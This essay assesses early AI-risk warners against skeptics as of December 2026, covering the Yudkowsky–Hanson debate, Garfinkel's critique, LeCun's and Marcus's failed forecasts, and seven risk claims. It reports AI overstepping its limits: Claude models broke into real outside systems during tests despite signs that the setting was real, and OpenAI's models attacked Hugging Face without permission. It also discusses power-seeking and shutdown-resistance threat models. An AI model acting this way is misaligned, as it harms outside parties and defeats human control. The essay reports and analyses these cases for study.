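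Hanson and Yudkowsky each made a concession that people tend to forget. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to work on the problem. He also described one way a sudden jump could happen. A computer copy of a human brain would be useless until it was almost perfect, so if computers were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies at once. Yudkowsky conceded that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun each other than that AIs as a group won't outrun people. If he was right about that, people could still lose control even if Hanson was right that no single project would pull far ahead of the others.

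### Who came closer

| Point in dispute | Yudkowsky | Hanson | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | A few deep insights into design | Content and many small improvements | Closer to Hanson |
| Resources needed | A small team and modest computers | A large community or economy | Hanson |
| Cyc, a database of hand-written common-sense facts | Hopeless | A reasonable approach | Yudkowsky |
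| How machines acquire human knowledge | With little data, thanks to good design | From databases like Cyc, or copied brains | Neither: from vast amounts of human writing |
| Number of leading projects | One | Many | Hanson so far |
| Speed of the final rise | Weeks to about two years | Fast growth across the economy | Undecided |

Garfinkel reaches a similar conclusion in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, and adds that Yudkowsky's arguments were much too weak for so extreme a forecast. Yudkowsky has said that he did better than Hanson. He points to DeepMind's Go programs, one of which taught itself in 2017 from the rules alone, without human games. That is a good example of design mattering more than content, though Go has perfect rules and a clear score. He credits Dario Amodei, not himself, with foreseeing that simply making neural networks larger would produce the early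 GPT models.

The newest evidence from the laboratories slightly supports Yudkowsky. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI's abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

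That is still far more computing than a basement project could do. A single processor running two billion steps a second, the kind Yudkowsky used in his estimates, would need about 1.6 billion years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because people need it to find better algorithms. "Algorithmic progress" could equally consist of thousands of small improvements, as Hanson expected, or a few deep ones.

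No single project has left the others behind. Kaplan's charts show pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies also released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. But outsiders see the leading companies' best work late. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic had three unreleased models, and the latest scored well above anything the company had released.

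The "sudden" half of claim 3 depends on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the laboratories' reports conflict on this point. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that AI systems are automating more of the work of building their successors. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

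Google DeepMind said that it saw no significant speed-up and that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, later called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

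Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers. If so, competitors could use Anthropic's discoveries, which is how Hanson expected leads to shrink. But Anthropic is also hiding them, as Yudkowsky expected a leading team to do.

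A doubling of pace in a year is fast for any industry, but slow enough for outsiders to notice and argue about, unlike a rise that lasts a week. If the pace then kept doubling every few months without much more money or staff, that would be good evidence for the prediction of a sudden rise.

### Real intrusions by AI models

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told the setting was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

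Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which exclude a separate one that British government testers reported. The models were also working on tasks people had given them. The incidents are therefore better evidence for claim 5, that intended goals are hard to instil, than for claim 4, that capable systems would tend to seek power.

An early prediction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was that a cleaning robot might break a vase or hide a mess. The intrusions resemble the broken vase. A model that hid what it had done would be like the robot hiding a mess, and would be much more worrying, because people would learn of such incidents only when the cover-up failed.

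A skeptic can reply that this was an ordinary accident. Somebody misconfigured a network and gave a program false information, and a human security tester who had been told the exercise was a drill might have acted as the models did. That explains part of what happened, but it doesn't explain why the models carried on when they had evidence that it wasn't a drill, and a careful human tester would at least have stopped to ask.

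Anthropic assessed its own products, and a company has an obvious reason to call them "reckless" rather than "deceitful". It also had a commercial reason to say nothing, so its admission of recklessness is more credible than its reassurance about deceit. Outside investigators with access to the full records could test both claims.

### Understanding values and acting on them

The early warners often wrote as if the hard part would be telling a machine what people want. In a 2007 story by Yudkowsky, a man with a wishing machine asks it to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine blows up the building, which throws her clear and kills her. No short instruction contains everything the man cares about. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky listed as one of his positions that a sentence like "make people happy" can't describe a safe AI's values.

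Today's language models would not misread that wish. If asked whether the man in the explosion example got what he wanted, they would say no. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that this should count against the early view, because models such as GPT-4 could judge outcomes much as an ordinary person would, although nobody had written human values down for them. He thought the warners should admit that this part of the problem had proved easier than they had suggested.

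Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had never expected a very intelligent machine to misunderstand people. They said the difficulty was making it care what people want, since it could understand this without caring, as a successful swindler does.

The reply is partly fair to the old texts. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser resists having its goal changed, and to do that well it has to understand what its makers want. That understanding would not help if machines gained it only after becoming too powerful to correct, but they have gained it while people can still retrain them or switch them off, and developers can use it to judge and train other systems. This makes the task easier than it looked in 2008, and the early writers hardly discussed the possibility.

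A model that knows what right conduct is may still not follow it. The models that broke into real systems could surely have explained why breaking into a stranger's network is wrong, but that knowledge did not reliably control what they did. In the same list from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that testing is not enough to guarantee that values have got across, and this claim has held up better than his remark about English sentences.

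Researchers could make progress on the dispute by measuring the gap between the moral judgments a model states and its behavior when nothing in its input suggests it is being watched. If the gap shrinks as models become more capable, that is evidence against claim 5. If it stays the same or grows, Yudkowsky's reply looks much stronger.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel argues only that people should not trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He had seen readers frightened by Yudkowsky's certainty of doom, and he worried that they would make poor decisions as a result. He thinks AI risk deserves serious attention, and in 2022 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

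Besides the failed forecasts of 1999 to 2005 and the debate with Hanson, Garfinkel criticises coherence arguments, which Yudkowsky put at the front of a 2016 introduction to AI risk. These start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a score. The researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour fits that description. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a score that rewards twitching. The theorem therefore can't show that advanced AI will chase distant goals or seek power, and Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky greatly overstated its strength.

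Garfinkel chose bad predictions on purpose and says so. He thinks this is normally bad practice, but fair for someone who is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successful predictions. A list chosen this way can show that someone is capable of serious overconfidence, but not how often he is overconfident. Garfinkel also gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something in the post.

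The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. He thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that few people have had better ideas about AI risk than Yudkowsky. He accepts that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would correct for that and still give his views considerable weight.

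Ngo worked through an example. Suppose a project is worth funding only if certain beliefs of Yudkowsky's are true. Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them, and Ngo is 10% sure. Halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% for overconfidence, then give it 30% of the weight and Ngo's own figure the remaining 70%:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The result is about twice Ngo's own figure. He thinks a factor of two rarely decides a grant in so uncertain a field.

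Shah disagreed, because some decisions depend heavily on the exact probability. Someone who thinks there is a 99.99% chance that AI will kill everyone should value work to prevent extinction by pandemic at a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth, since the people it saves would almost certainly die anyway. Someone who puts the chance of doom below 50% would reduce its value by less than half, and so would spend money very differently.

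Ngo's and Garfinkel's assessments serve different needs. Someone deciding in 2008 whether to read about AI risk at all would have done well to listen to Yudkowsky. But there is little reason today to take his figure over anyone else's when deciding whether the chance of doom is 5% or 99%. He has a good record on whether the subject was important and a poor one on how events would unfold, and nobody can yet have a record on predicting doom.

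One of Yudkowsky's defenders objected that a critic had refused to count Yudkowsky's informal successes because they came without probabilities, but had then welcomed Garfinkel's equally informal list of failures. The objection is fair, because an onlooker can require probabilities or accept informal predictions but should apply the same standard to successes and failures.

### Matthews's change of mind

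The journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and was dismayed to find everyone talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals was wasting itself on a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he admits he was plainly wrong.

His account is useful because it describes the rules of thumb for judging dissent that misled him. Only a small community was worried, and he thought that if AI were really so important, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and banks and insurers would be preparing for the shock. He also saw himself as a grumpy empiricist and distrusted any argument that needed much imagination. He has since concluded that the big institutions are bad at predicting such things, or don't really try.

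Matthews says his mistake was refusing to consider that AI might become hugely important quite soon. He does not say he should have accepted the warners' estimates of the danger, on which they disagreed, but he does conclude that he should now trust their community "much, much more". He mentions two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts at the end of 2024 for AI in 2025 were very accurate. Their main error was underestimating how much AI companies would earn.

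One objection is that some group was likely to be right by luck. Suppose ten small communities each predict a different strange future, and each has a 10% chance of being right by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and people will then call the winners prophets. Matthews can partly answer this objection because he didn't pick the early warners after they had succeeded. He met and criticised them in 2015, long before anyone knew the result. But the people he now remembers best from the conference are those who went on to do well, such as Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. He also cites a case where the same sort of speculation went badly, the forecasts of the extropians, whose mailing list some of the early warners came from.

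People also easily extend trust to subjects where nobody has earned it. One reader replied that, by Matthews's reasoning, people should be equally ready to believe those who say AI systems may be conscious. But predicting that machines will write good software is no evidence of insight into whether they feel anything. The same caution applies to predictions of catastrophe, which depend on claims about goals and control that can't be tested by seeing whether AI writes better software.

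Other readers accepted that the community had been right about the pace of AI but doubted that it had done any good. One could not name a breakthrough that had made AI safer, and suspected that companies would have done much of the research anyway to make reliable products. Another said the early warners might have made the race start sooner by getting the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI interested. Both points concern claim 7, on remedies, so even a perfect record on claims 1 and 2 would not refute them.

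Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. That doesn't make his admission insincere, but it gives him reasons to think well of the people his employer funds. His evidence is still strong enough to support a narrower conclusion, that people who foresaw rapid progress when most experts didn't should get a hearing when they predict more of it. Matthews, for example, is still extremely skeptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses them.

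### Learning from events or rescuing a theory

The case for AI risk has changed a great deal since 2008. The expected developer is now a handful of companies with enormous data centres rather than a small team in a basement. Warners used to fear that a programmer would write down the wrong goal, and now mostly fear that training will produce a goal nobody chose. Garfinkel observes that many of them are no longer convinced by sudden take-off, which was the foundation of the classic argument. The conclusion has stayed the same while the arguments for it have changed, which also happens when people refuse to give up a failed theory.

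Scientists often change their theories when facts go against them. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought this healthy if the new version also makes new predictions and some of them come true. If each revision only explains away the latest failure, he considered the theory to be degenerating.

The gradual version of the warning passes this test reasonably well. If progress is gradual, weaker systems should visibly misbehave first, whereas a single AI that leaps from harmless to overwhelming may give people no warning. In 2016 *Concrete Problems* described harmful side effects and cheating on objectives as things to expect from ordinary trained systems. By 2026 companies were reporting real harm from roughly the kind of side effects it described. The prediction could have failed, because training might have made systems more careful as fast as it made them more able.

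Defenders of the sudden version have a harder time claiming credit. One replied to Garfinkel that any take-off lasting between a week and ten years would support the classic argument, and that it mattered little whether it took a week or a year. Yudkowsky's remark about two years shows that this flexibility was not purely an afterthought. But in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he required only that AI gain ability very rapidly, or reach a large advantage over people, or some mixture of the two. A claim that allows for so many speeds is unlikely to be wrong about speed, so it should get little credit when AI advances quickly.

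Yudkowsky also became more confident of doom, which is odd because his predictions about how AI would arrive did rather badly in the meantime. He recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early years, and he later told a reporter it was 99.5%. He may have other grounds, such as faster progress than expected and too little success in alignment research. But those are new arguments and need defending separately, because losing a premise can't have made the old ones stronger.

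Muehlhauser, Russell and Carlsmith handled this better. Before anyone could know how gradual progress would be, each gave a version of the case for AI risk that didn't depend on a sudden leap, and none claimed to be nearly certain. They therefore had little to retract when Hanson's side of the 2008 debate turned out to be closer to the truth.

### The seven claims in December 2026

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason | What could change it |
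|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI is feasible and momentous | Supported | Day-long software tasks and famous open problems in mathematics | A long halt well short of human ability in most fields |
| 2. It could come within decades | Supported | Time horizons growing about tenfold a year | The same |
| 3a. Progress will be sudden | Undecided | Conflicting reports on whether AI speeds up its own development | A pace that doubles every few months without much more money or staff, or one that levels off |
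| 3b. One project will leave the rest behind | Contradicted so far | Several laboratories are close together, and all use enormous resources | A lasting lead that competitors can't copy |
| 4. Capable systems would tend to seek power | Undecided | The intrusions served tasks that people had set | Systems that gather resources or resist shutdown when no task calls for it |
| 5. Intended goals are hard to instil | Supported for present systems; undecided for superhuman ones | Models understand people's values but don't reliably act on them | A gap between words and conduct that shrinks as ability grows |
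| 6. Catastrophe is the likely default | Undecided | No system yet has the ability the claim assumes | Evidence on claims 4 and 5 from much stronger systems |
| 7a. A small group should build a safe superintelligence first | Contradicted | The institute that proposed it gave up the plan | Very little |
| 7b. Today's proposed remedies would help | Undecided | Nobody knows what would have happened without the research and rules so far | Comparisons between laboratories or countries that did and did not adopt them |

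## Judging skeptics who claim the standing of dissenters

Skeptics of AI risk have made predictions too, and some now claim to be the dissenters. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Yann LeCun says that people who expect superintelligence from today's methods "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized". The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) writes in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that the worst thing a person can be in the AI world is a skeptic. Both describe how other people treat them, which is not direct evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

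### A minority in which group?

LeCun is an insider by training and position. He shared the Turing Award, spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and left in November 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs. He can claim to be a dissenter only because he thinks that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that AI poses no threat to humanity's survival.

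On the first, he complains of a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley in an interview partly reproduced in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026). This fairly describes the leading laboratories, but AI researchers as a whole were closer to his view. In an AAAI survey of 475 people for a March 2025 report, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. TBPN Digest's *Yann LeCun says LLMs are a dead end* (2025) also points out that the programmer George Hotz said nearly the same thing in 2021.

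On the second view he is in the minority, since most researchers think the danger deserves some attention. Yet he presents the other side as the fringe. The Decoder quotes him calling the warners a "relatively small number of radicals" with rich, frightened donors, and saying it had "become necessary to oppose" them. So he holds their small numbers against the warners but treats being in a minority as a sign of independence in his own case.

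The other well-known skeptics differ a great deal in how far they are outsiders.

| Skeptic | Outsider in what sense | What they mainly doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Views only | That LLMs lead to human-level AI, and that capable AI is a threat to survival |
| Andrew Ng | None | That extinction is a realistic worry |
| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | Views; trained in a neighbouring field | That LLMs can become reliable |
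| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton | None | That AI will transform the world suddenly or escape control |
| Eryk Salvaggio | Credentials and views | That AGI is on its way |
| Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner | Credentials and post | That AI can do the jobs its sellers say it can |
| Followers of the physicist David Deutsch | Mostly credentials and views | That LLMs can create new knowledge |
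| David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI | Credentials, but he held power | That human-level AI was close |

Sacks attacked a view that many laboratory heads hold, but he did so from the White House. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took a similar position in September 2026 when he called the attack on Hugging Face the "responsibility of OpenAI management", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Officials like these may be right, but they risk little by contradicting an industry they help govern.

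Some people called skeptics don't want the label. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge compared AI skeptics to what George Orwell called a "permanent and pensioned opposition", which can criticise for ever because it never has to decide anything. It exempted a few whom its writer admires, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell thanked him in a comment but said she preferred to think of herself as an AI scientist, since testing claims is a scientist's job.

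### Printing presses, heresy and controversial statements

Few skeptics seem to compare themselves with Galileo outright. LeCun came close at the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, while defending companies that release their models for anyone to use. He recalled that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist the printing press, and said that anyone who blocks AI as too dangerous is a "medieval obscurantist". The journalist who covered the talk, rather than LeCun himself, described him as taking apart the industry consensus "one heresy at a time".

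Finocchiaro advised examining the likeness, and LLMs are only partly like a printing press. LeCun told the audience that LLMs, like a press, spread knowledge and don't generate it. That was already doubtful in mid-2026, and it is wrong now that AI has produced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Unlike a press, an AI can also break into another company's systems.

More often, skeptics present their opposition as a kind of credential. In a talk that Brown University (2026) wrote up, LeCun introduced one of his points with "Here's another controversial statement". As he left Meta, he told the *Financial Times* that some colleagues would like him to stop calling LLMs a dead end. "I'm not wrong," he said, and added that his integrity as a scientist would not let him keep quiet, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His response shows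 that he is sincere and stubborn, but not that he is right, since a mistaken scientist with the same temperament would have said the same.

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech presents outsider status as a form of expertise. Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* (2026) quotes his view that computer scientists are "not very good" at placing AI in its social and historical context. He may well be right, and that is a reason to consult historians about how governments would react. But historians have no special knowledge of what training will produce inside a model, so computer scientists' weakness on social context doesn't give historians more authority on that question.

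LeCun can offer a record, which counts for more than opposition. Other researchers mocked his work on neural networks for years, but it became the basis of modern AI. In a 2023 interview, *Yann LeCun*, TIME asked whether this made him more confident in his current unpopular opinions. He didn't claim that it did, and said he had always been opinionated.

Yann LeCun was right about neural networks when most of the field was wrong, and by Goldman's test of track records that should count for something. But Hinton and Bengio have the same record from the same work and came to the opposite conclusion about the danger, so an onlooker can't use that record to decide which of the three to believe.

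### What language models were supposed to be unable to do

In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He said no text explains this because it is too obvious, and concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, however large the model. By 2023 ordinary chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

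His main technical argument came in a talk in May 2023. According to the notes of bitdribble (2023), in *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*, he said that a model which writes one word after another drifts away from the correct answer exponentially, and that nobody could fix this with the current design. Suppose each word has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n words is still correct is then:

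(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and an answer of 1,000 words, the chance of a correct answer is about 1 in 23,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If the model corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.01% and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 90%. Newer systems do something like this when they write out long chains of reasoning, run code to test an idea and go back when it fails. LeCun found a real weakness but was wrong that it couldn't be fixed.

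In January 2025 he said at Davos that intelligent behaviour needs an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning, and that LLMs were "not capable of any of this". He also said that nobody knew how to build agents (World Economic Forum, *Debating Technology*). Six months later AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026 he was still saying that LLMs "absolutely cannot" plan. By late that year, models were completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

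LeCun can reply that these systems are no longer plain LLMs. In the same Davos talk he complained that developers were bolting "warts" onto the models to get a little reasoning out of them. The distinction is reasonable, but it would save his forecast only if the additions accounted for most of what the systems can do. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes his prediction that sensible people would stop using LLMs "as the central component of an AI system", and a language model that can run code is still the central component.

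By October 2026 his claim had become narrower. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that, speaking in Seoul, he accepted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics and rested his case on the physical world. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, he said, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He has made some version of this argument all along, and it is much better supported than his claims about reasoning. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, he also admits that he hadn't expected simple prediction to work so well for text.

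Gary Marcus published an essay in March 2022 arguing that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He thought that more data and computing power would not make the systems trustworthy, and that developers would need to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. He was wrong about ability, since GPT-4 followed a year later. The need for symbolic methods is less clear. Some successful mathematical systems did combine the two, but the models that reached gold standard at the Olympiad in 2025 worked in ordinary language. He did better on trustworthiness, correctly predicting in March 2024 that no dependable fix for models inventing facts would appear that year.

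In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that by 2029 AI would pass at most two of five tests: following the plot of a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. It now looks much riskier for Marcus than it did, because of the tests on code and proofs, though AI probably won't pass the cooking test for a while.

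Followers of David Deutsch make a more philosophical argument. Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks people create knowledge by guessing at new explanations and criticising them. On this view, the explanations aren't hidden in past data, so a system that learns patterns from data can't produce them, however large it is. His followers add Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could state next year's discovery would already have made it.

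Popper's point applies to the content of a discovery but not to its likelihood. In 2024, someone could have estimated the chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody could have written down the proof. If the argument ruled out all such forecasts, it would also rule out the forecast that LLMs will never get there. The proofs also count against the first argument, that LLMs only remix, because nobody had them before. A follower can still reply that people chose those problems, and that choosing a good problem is the creative part. That may be true, but the machines would still have done much more than remix.

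### Where the skeptics did well

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because firms have to find uses for an invention, reorganise around it and satisfy regulators. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners first had to redesign the buildings.

So far, the job market has matched the skeptics' expectations better than those of some company heads. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, compares Dario Amodei's warning that AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work with American job figures. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026, and 77% of the class of 2025 found work within three months, up from about 63% the year before.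 A few months of data can't show whether the effect is slow or hasn't started, but people who predicted mass unemployment by mid-2026 were wrong.

This success is weak evidence for the skeptics over the warners, because Yudkowsky also expected ordinary life to continue until shortly before the end. It does count against the executives, and LeCun has a point when he advises people to ask economists rather than executives.

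Slow adoption also delays only the harms that depend on adoption. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems before any bank or hospital had reorganised around them. A laboratory can use its strongest system internally long before anyone else buys it.

The skeptics were right about unreliability as well. If a model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails at a constant rate, which is only an approximation, its success rate on a task of t hours is:

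0.5^(t/27)

To succeed 99% of the time, the model would have to be limited to tasks that take a person about 23 minutes. Doctorow's best-known argument starts from this gap. He says that AI can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss to replace you with an AI that can't do your job. The claim that AI can't do your job is less true each year, but the claim about the salesman describes how people behave when they buy a product they can't judge, and it could remain true for a long time.

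| Prediction | Who and when | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone will never teach a model that an object moves with the table under it | LeCun, January 2022 | Failed by 2023 |
| Deep learning is hitting a wall | Marcus, March 2022 | Failed on ability, partly right on reliability |
| LLMs will revolutionise software engineering | LeCun, May 2023 | Held |
| Nobody in their right mind will use today's kind of LLM in five years | LeCun, May 2023 | Due in 2028; looks unlikely |
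| No dependable cure for invented facts in 2024 | Marcus, March 2024 | Held |
| A new kind of AI will emerge in three to five years | LeCun, January 2025 | Due between 2028 and 2030 |
| AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Held so far, but the best models have caught up with superforecasters |
| No "country of geniuses in a data center" next year | LeCun, mid-2026 | Due at the end of 2027 |

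LeCun also said in June 2026 that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). A crash would show that investors had paid too much, but it would be little evidence of what the models can do, just as the crash of 2000 was little evidence of what the internet could do.

### Doubting the danger

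In the 2023 interview with TIME, LeCun gives three reasons for thinking that capable AI would be safe. The first is that intelligence has nothing to do with wanting to take over. He thinks evolution gave the urge to dominate to social animals that live in hierarchies, and says that orangutans are intelligent but solitary and have no desire to dominate others.

He is right that being clever doesn't make something ambitious. But the argument for claim 4, that capable systems would tend to seek power, doesn't depend on that link. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. Orangutans are also a poor example, because people have cleared much of their forest for timber and palm oil without any wish to dominate them.

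His second reason is that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet aircraft. Nobody would have put a thousand passengers on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process. Warners accept that trial and error works when people survive the errors. They disagree with him about whether a test of a very capable system can be contained. The events of 2026 support the warners' view, because models escaped a test that was supposed to be closed and attacked real companies.

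LeCun draws a different lesson from those events. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about them and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed enclosures. Better enclosures would have helped. But Wiener worried about his bottle factory because it, too, was doing exactly what its owner had asked. LeCun's description fits claim 5, that intended goals are hard to instil, at least as well as it fits his lack of concern.

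His third and most interesting reason is that he wants to build systems that choose their actions by predicting the results and that can't, by construction, produce an output that breaks certain built-in rules. He compares writing these rules to writing laws. If this worked, it would answer claim 5. But people find loopholes in laws, and courts exist partly because no legislature foresees every case. Nobody has built such a system anywhere near human level, so there is nothing to test yet.

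Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on a new design. They argue that a system which takes orders too literally, like the paperclip maximiser, would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. People would also limit what it could reach, monitor it and keep ways to stop it. This is a good argument against a machine that is both foolish and powerful, but it is weaker against one that behaves well during testing. It also assumes that machines get power only when people give it to them, whereas OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face without permission.

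In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, SE Gyges argues that AI is roughly a normal science, dangerous as physics and biology are, "but perhaps more so". It follows that doom is not nearly certain and that a long ban is not the only rational response. Most warners would agree with both conclusions. But physics led to nuclear weapons and biology to the study of lethal germs, and governments restrict both, so there is still a lot to worry about even if AI is a normal science.

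Ng's present argument is mainly about claim 7, on remedies. When the statement on extinction appeared in 2023, he replied with *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023) and said he greatly respected some of the signatories. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), he compared fear of AI to fear of nuclear power. In his view, the fear of nuclear power held back a clean source of energy and so led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. Excessive caution can kill people, and anyone who proposes slowing AI down should count the cures that would be delayed. But how much caution is excessive depends on the size of the danger, which the comparison assumes is small.

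Ng also wrote that the extinction argument had failed and that "our community beat it back", citing a British study of which messages alarm the public. That study is evidence about whether the argument persuades people, not whether it is correct. It is also odd for someone who claims to be a dissenter to say his side has won.

Salvaggio thinks belief in superintelligence is itself a danger, because it leads people to trust brittle systems with decisions about welfare, policing or work. He argues that when a model gives a harmful answer, calling it a scheming mind makes it seem more powerful, while calling it a faulty product lowers people's trust. He wants AI policymakers to learn from the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose dangerous design led to better safety rules. These are sensible points about present harms, but his view of the technology has held up less well. In 2025 he wrote that people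 often mistake more fluent language for better reasoning. They do, but fluency can't make a false proof pass a computer's check.

Deutsch's followers also make a moral argument. They expect a real AGI to be a person, and think that a mind that understood the world better than we do would understand why killing is wrong. They would cooperate with such an AGI rather than confine it. Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett, that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it, applies here too.

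### Two kinds of skeptic after the same surprise

Someone who was wrong about what AI could do may still be right that it is safe. Imagine two skeptics in 2015. One gives very capable AI a 5% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of causing catastrophe. The other gives it a 95% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 2% chance of causing catastrophe. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are close, at 2.5% and 1.9%, so they may well sign the same letters. If very capable AI then arrives, the first skeptic has to raise the estimate to 50%, but the second only to 2%.

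Marcus is somewhat like the first. He never thought weak AI was harmless, and in May 2023 he testified beside Sam Altman before a US Senate committee and asked for regulation. LeCun looks more like the second. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks human-level AI could be five to ten years away, though not through LLMs, so his calm doesn't depend on human-level AI being far off.

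But LeCun's two views are not completely separate. His built-in rules are meant for the systems he hopes to build. He said at Davos in 2025 that existing models were "not very controllable", and a year later he called agents based on LLMs "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). He may have meant that they would make bad products, not that they would kill people. But if LLMs reach human level first, his third reason for calm won't apply to them, and he will have to rely on his arguments about orangutans and jets.

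It is also fair to trust a forecaster's judgement less after several confident mistakes. This applies to LeCun's "zero concerns" as it did to Yudkowsky's 99.5%. It is a reason to discount LeCun's certainty, but his arguments about control need separate answers.

### Pessimists who say they have been silenced

Some people at the other extreme also claim that the establishment, by which they mean the AI safety community, is suppressing them. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, a writer who signs himself "A. Nobody" (funnyfranco, 2025) argues that the field tolerates only "managed pessimism". In his account, researchers may say that alignment is hard or that time is short, but anyone who says it is too late becomes "a heretic". He attributes this to incentives, arguing that no one gets a grant for saying that nothing can be done.

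He cites two precedents. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and physicists resisted quantum mechanics because it offended their intuitions. The philosopher David Thorstad replied that he had downvoted the essay partly because the second example is so weak. Academics developed quantum mechanics, and other academics accepted it after rigorous tests. Standards were strict because most new theories in physics are false. The writer answered that he objected to ignoring people from outside the accepted channels, not to rigour.

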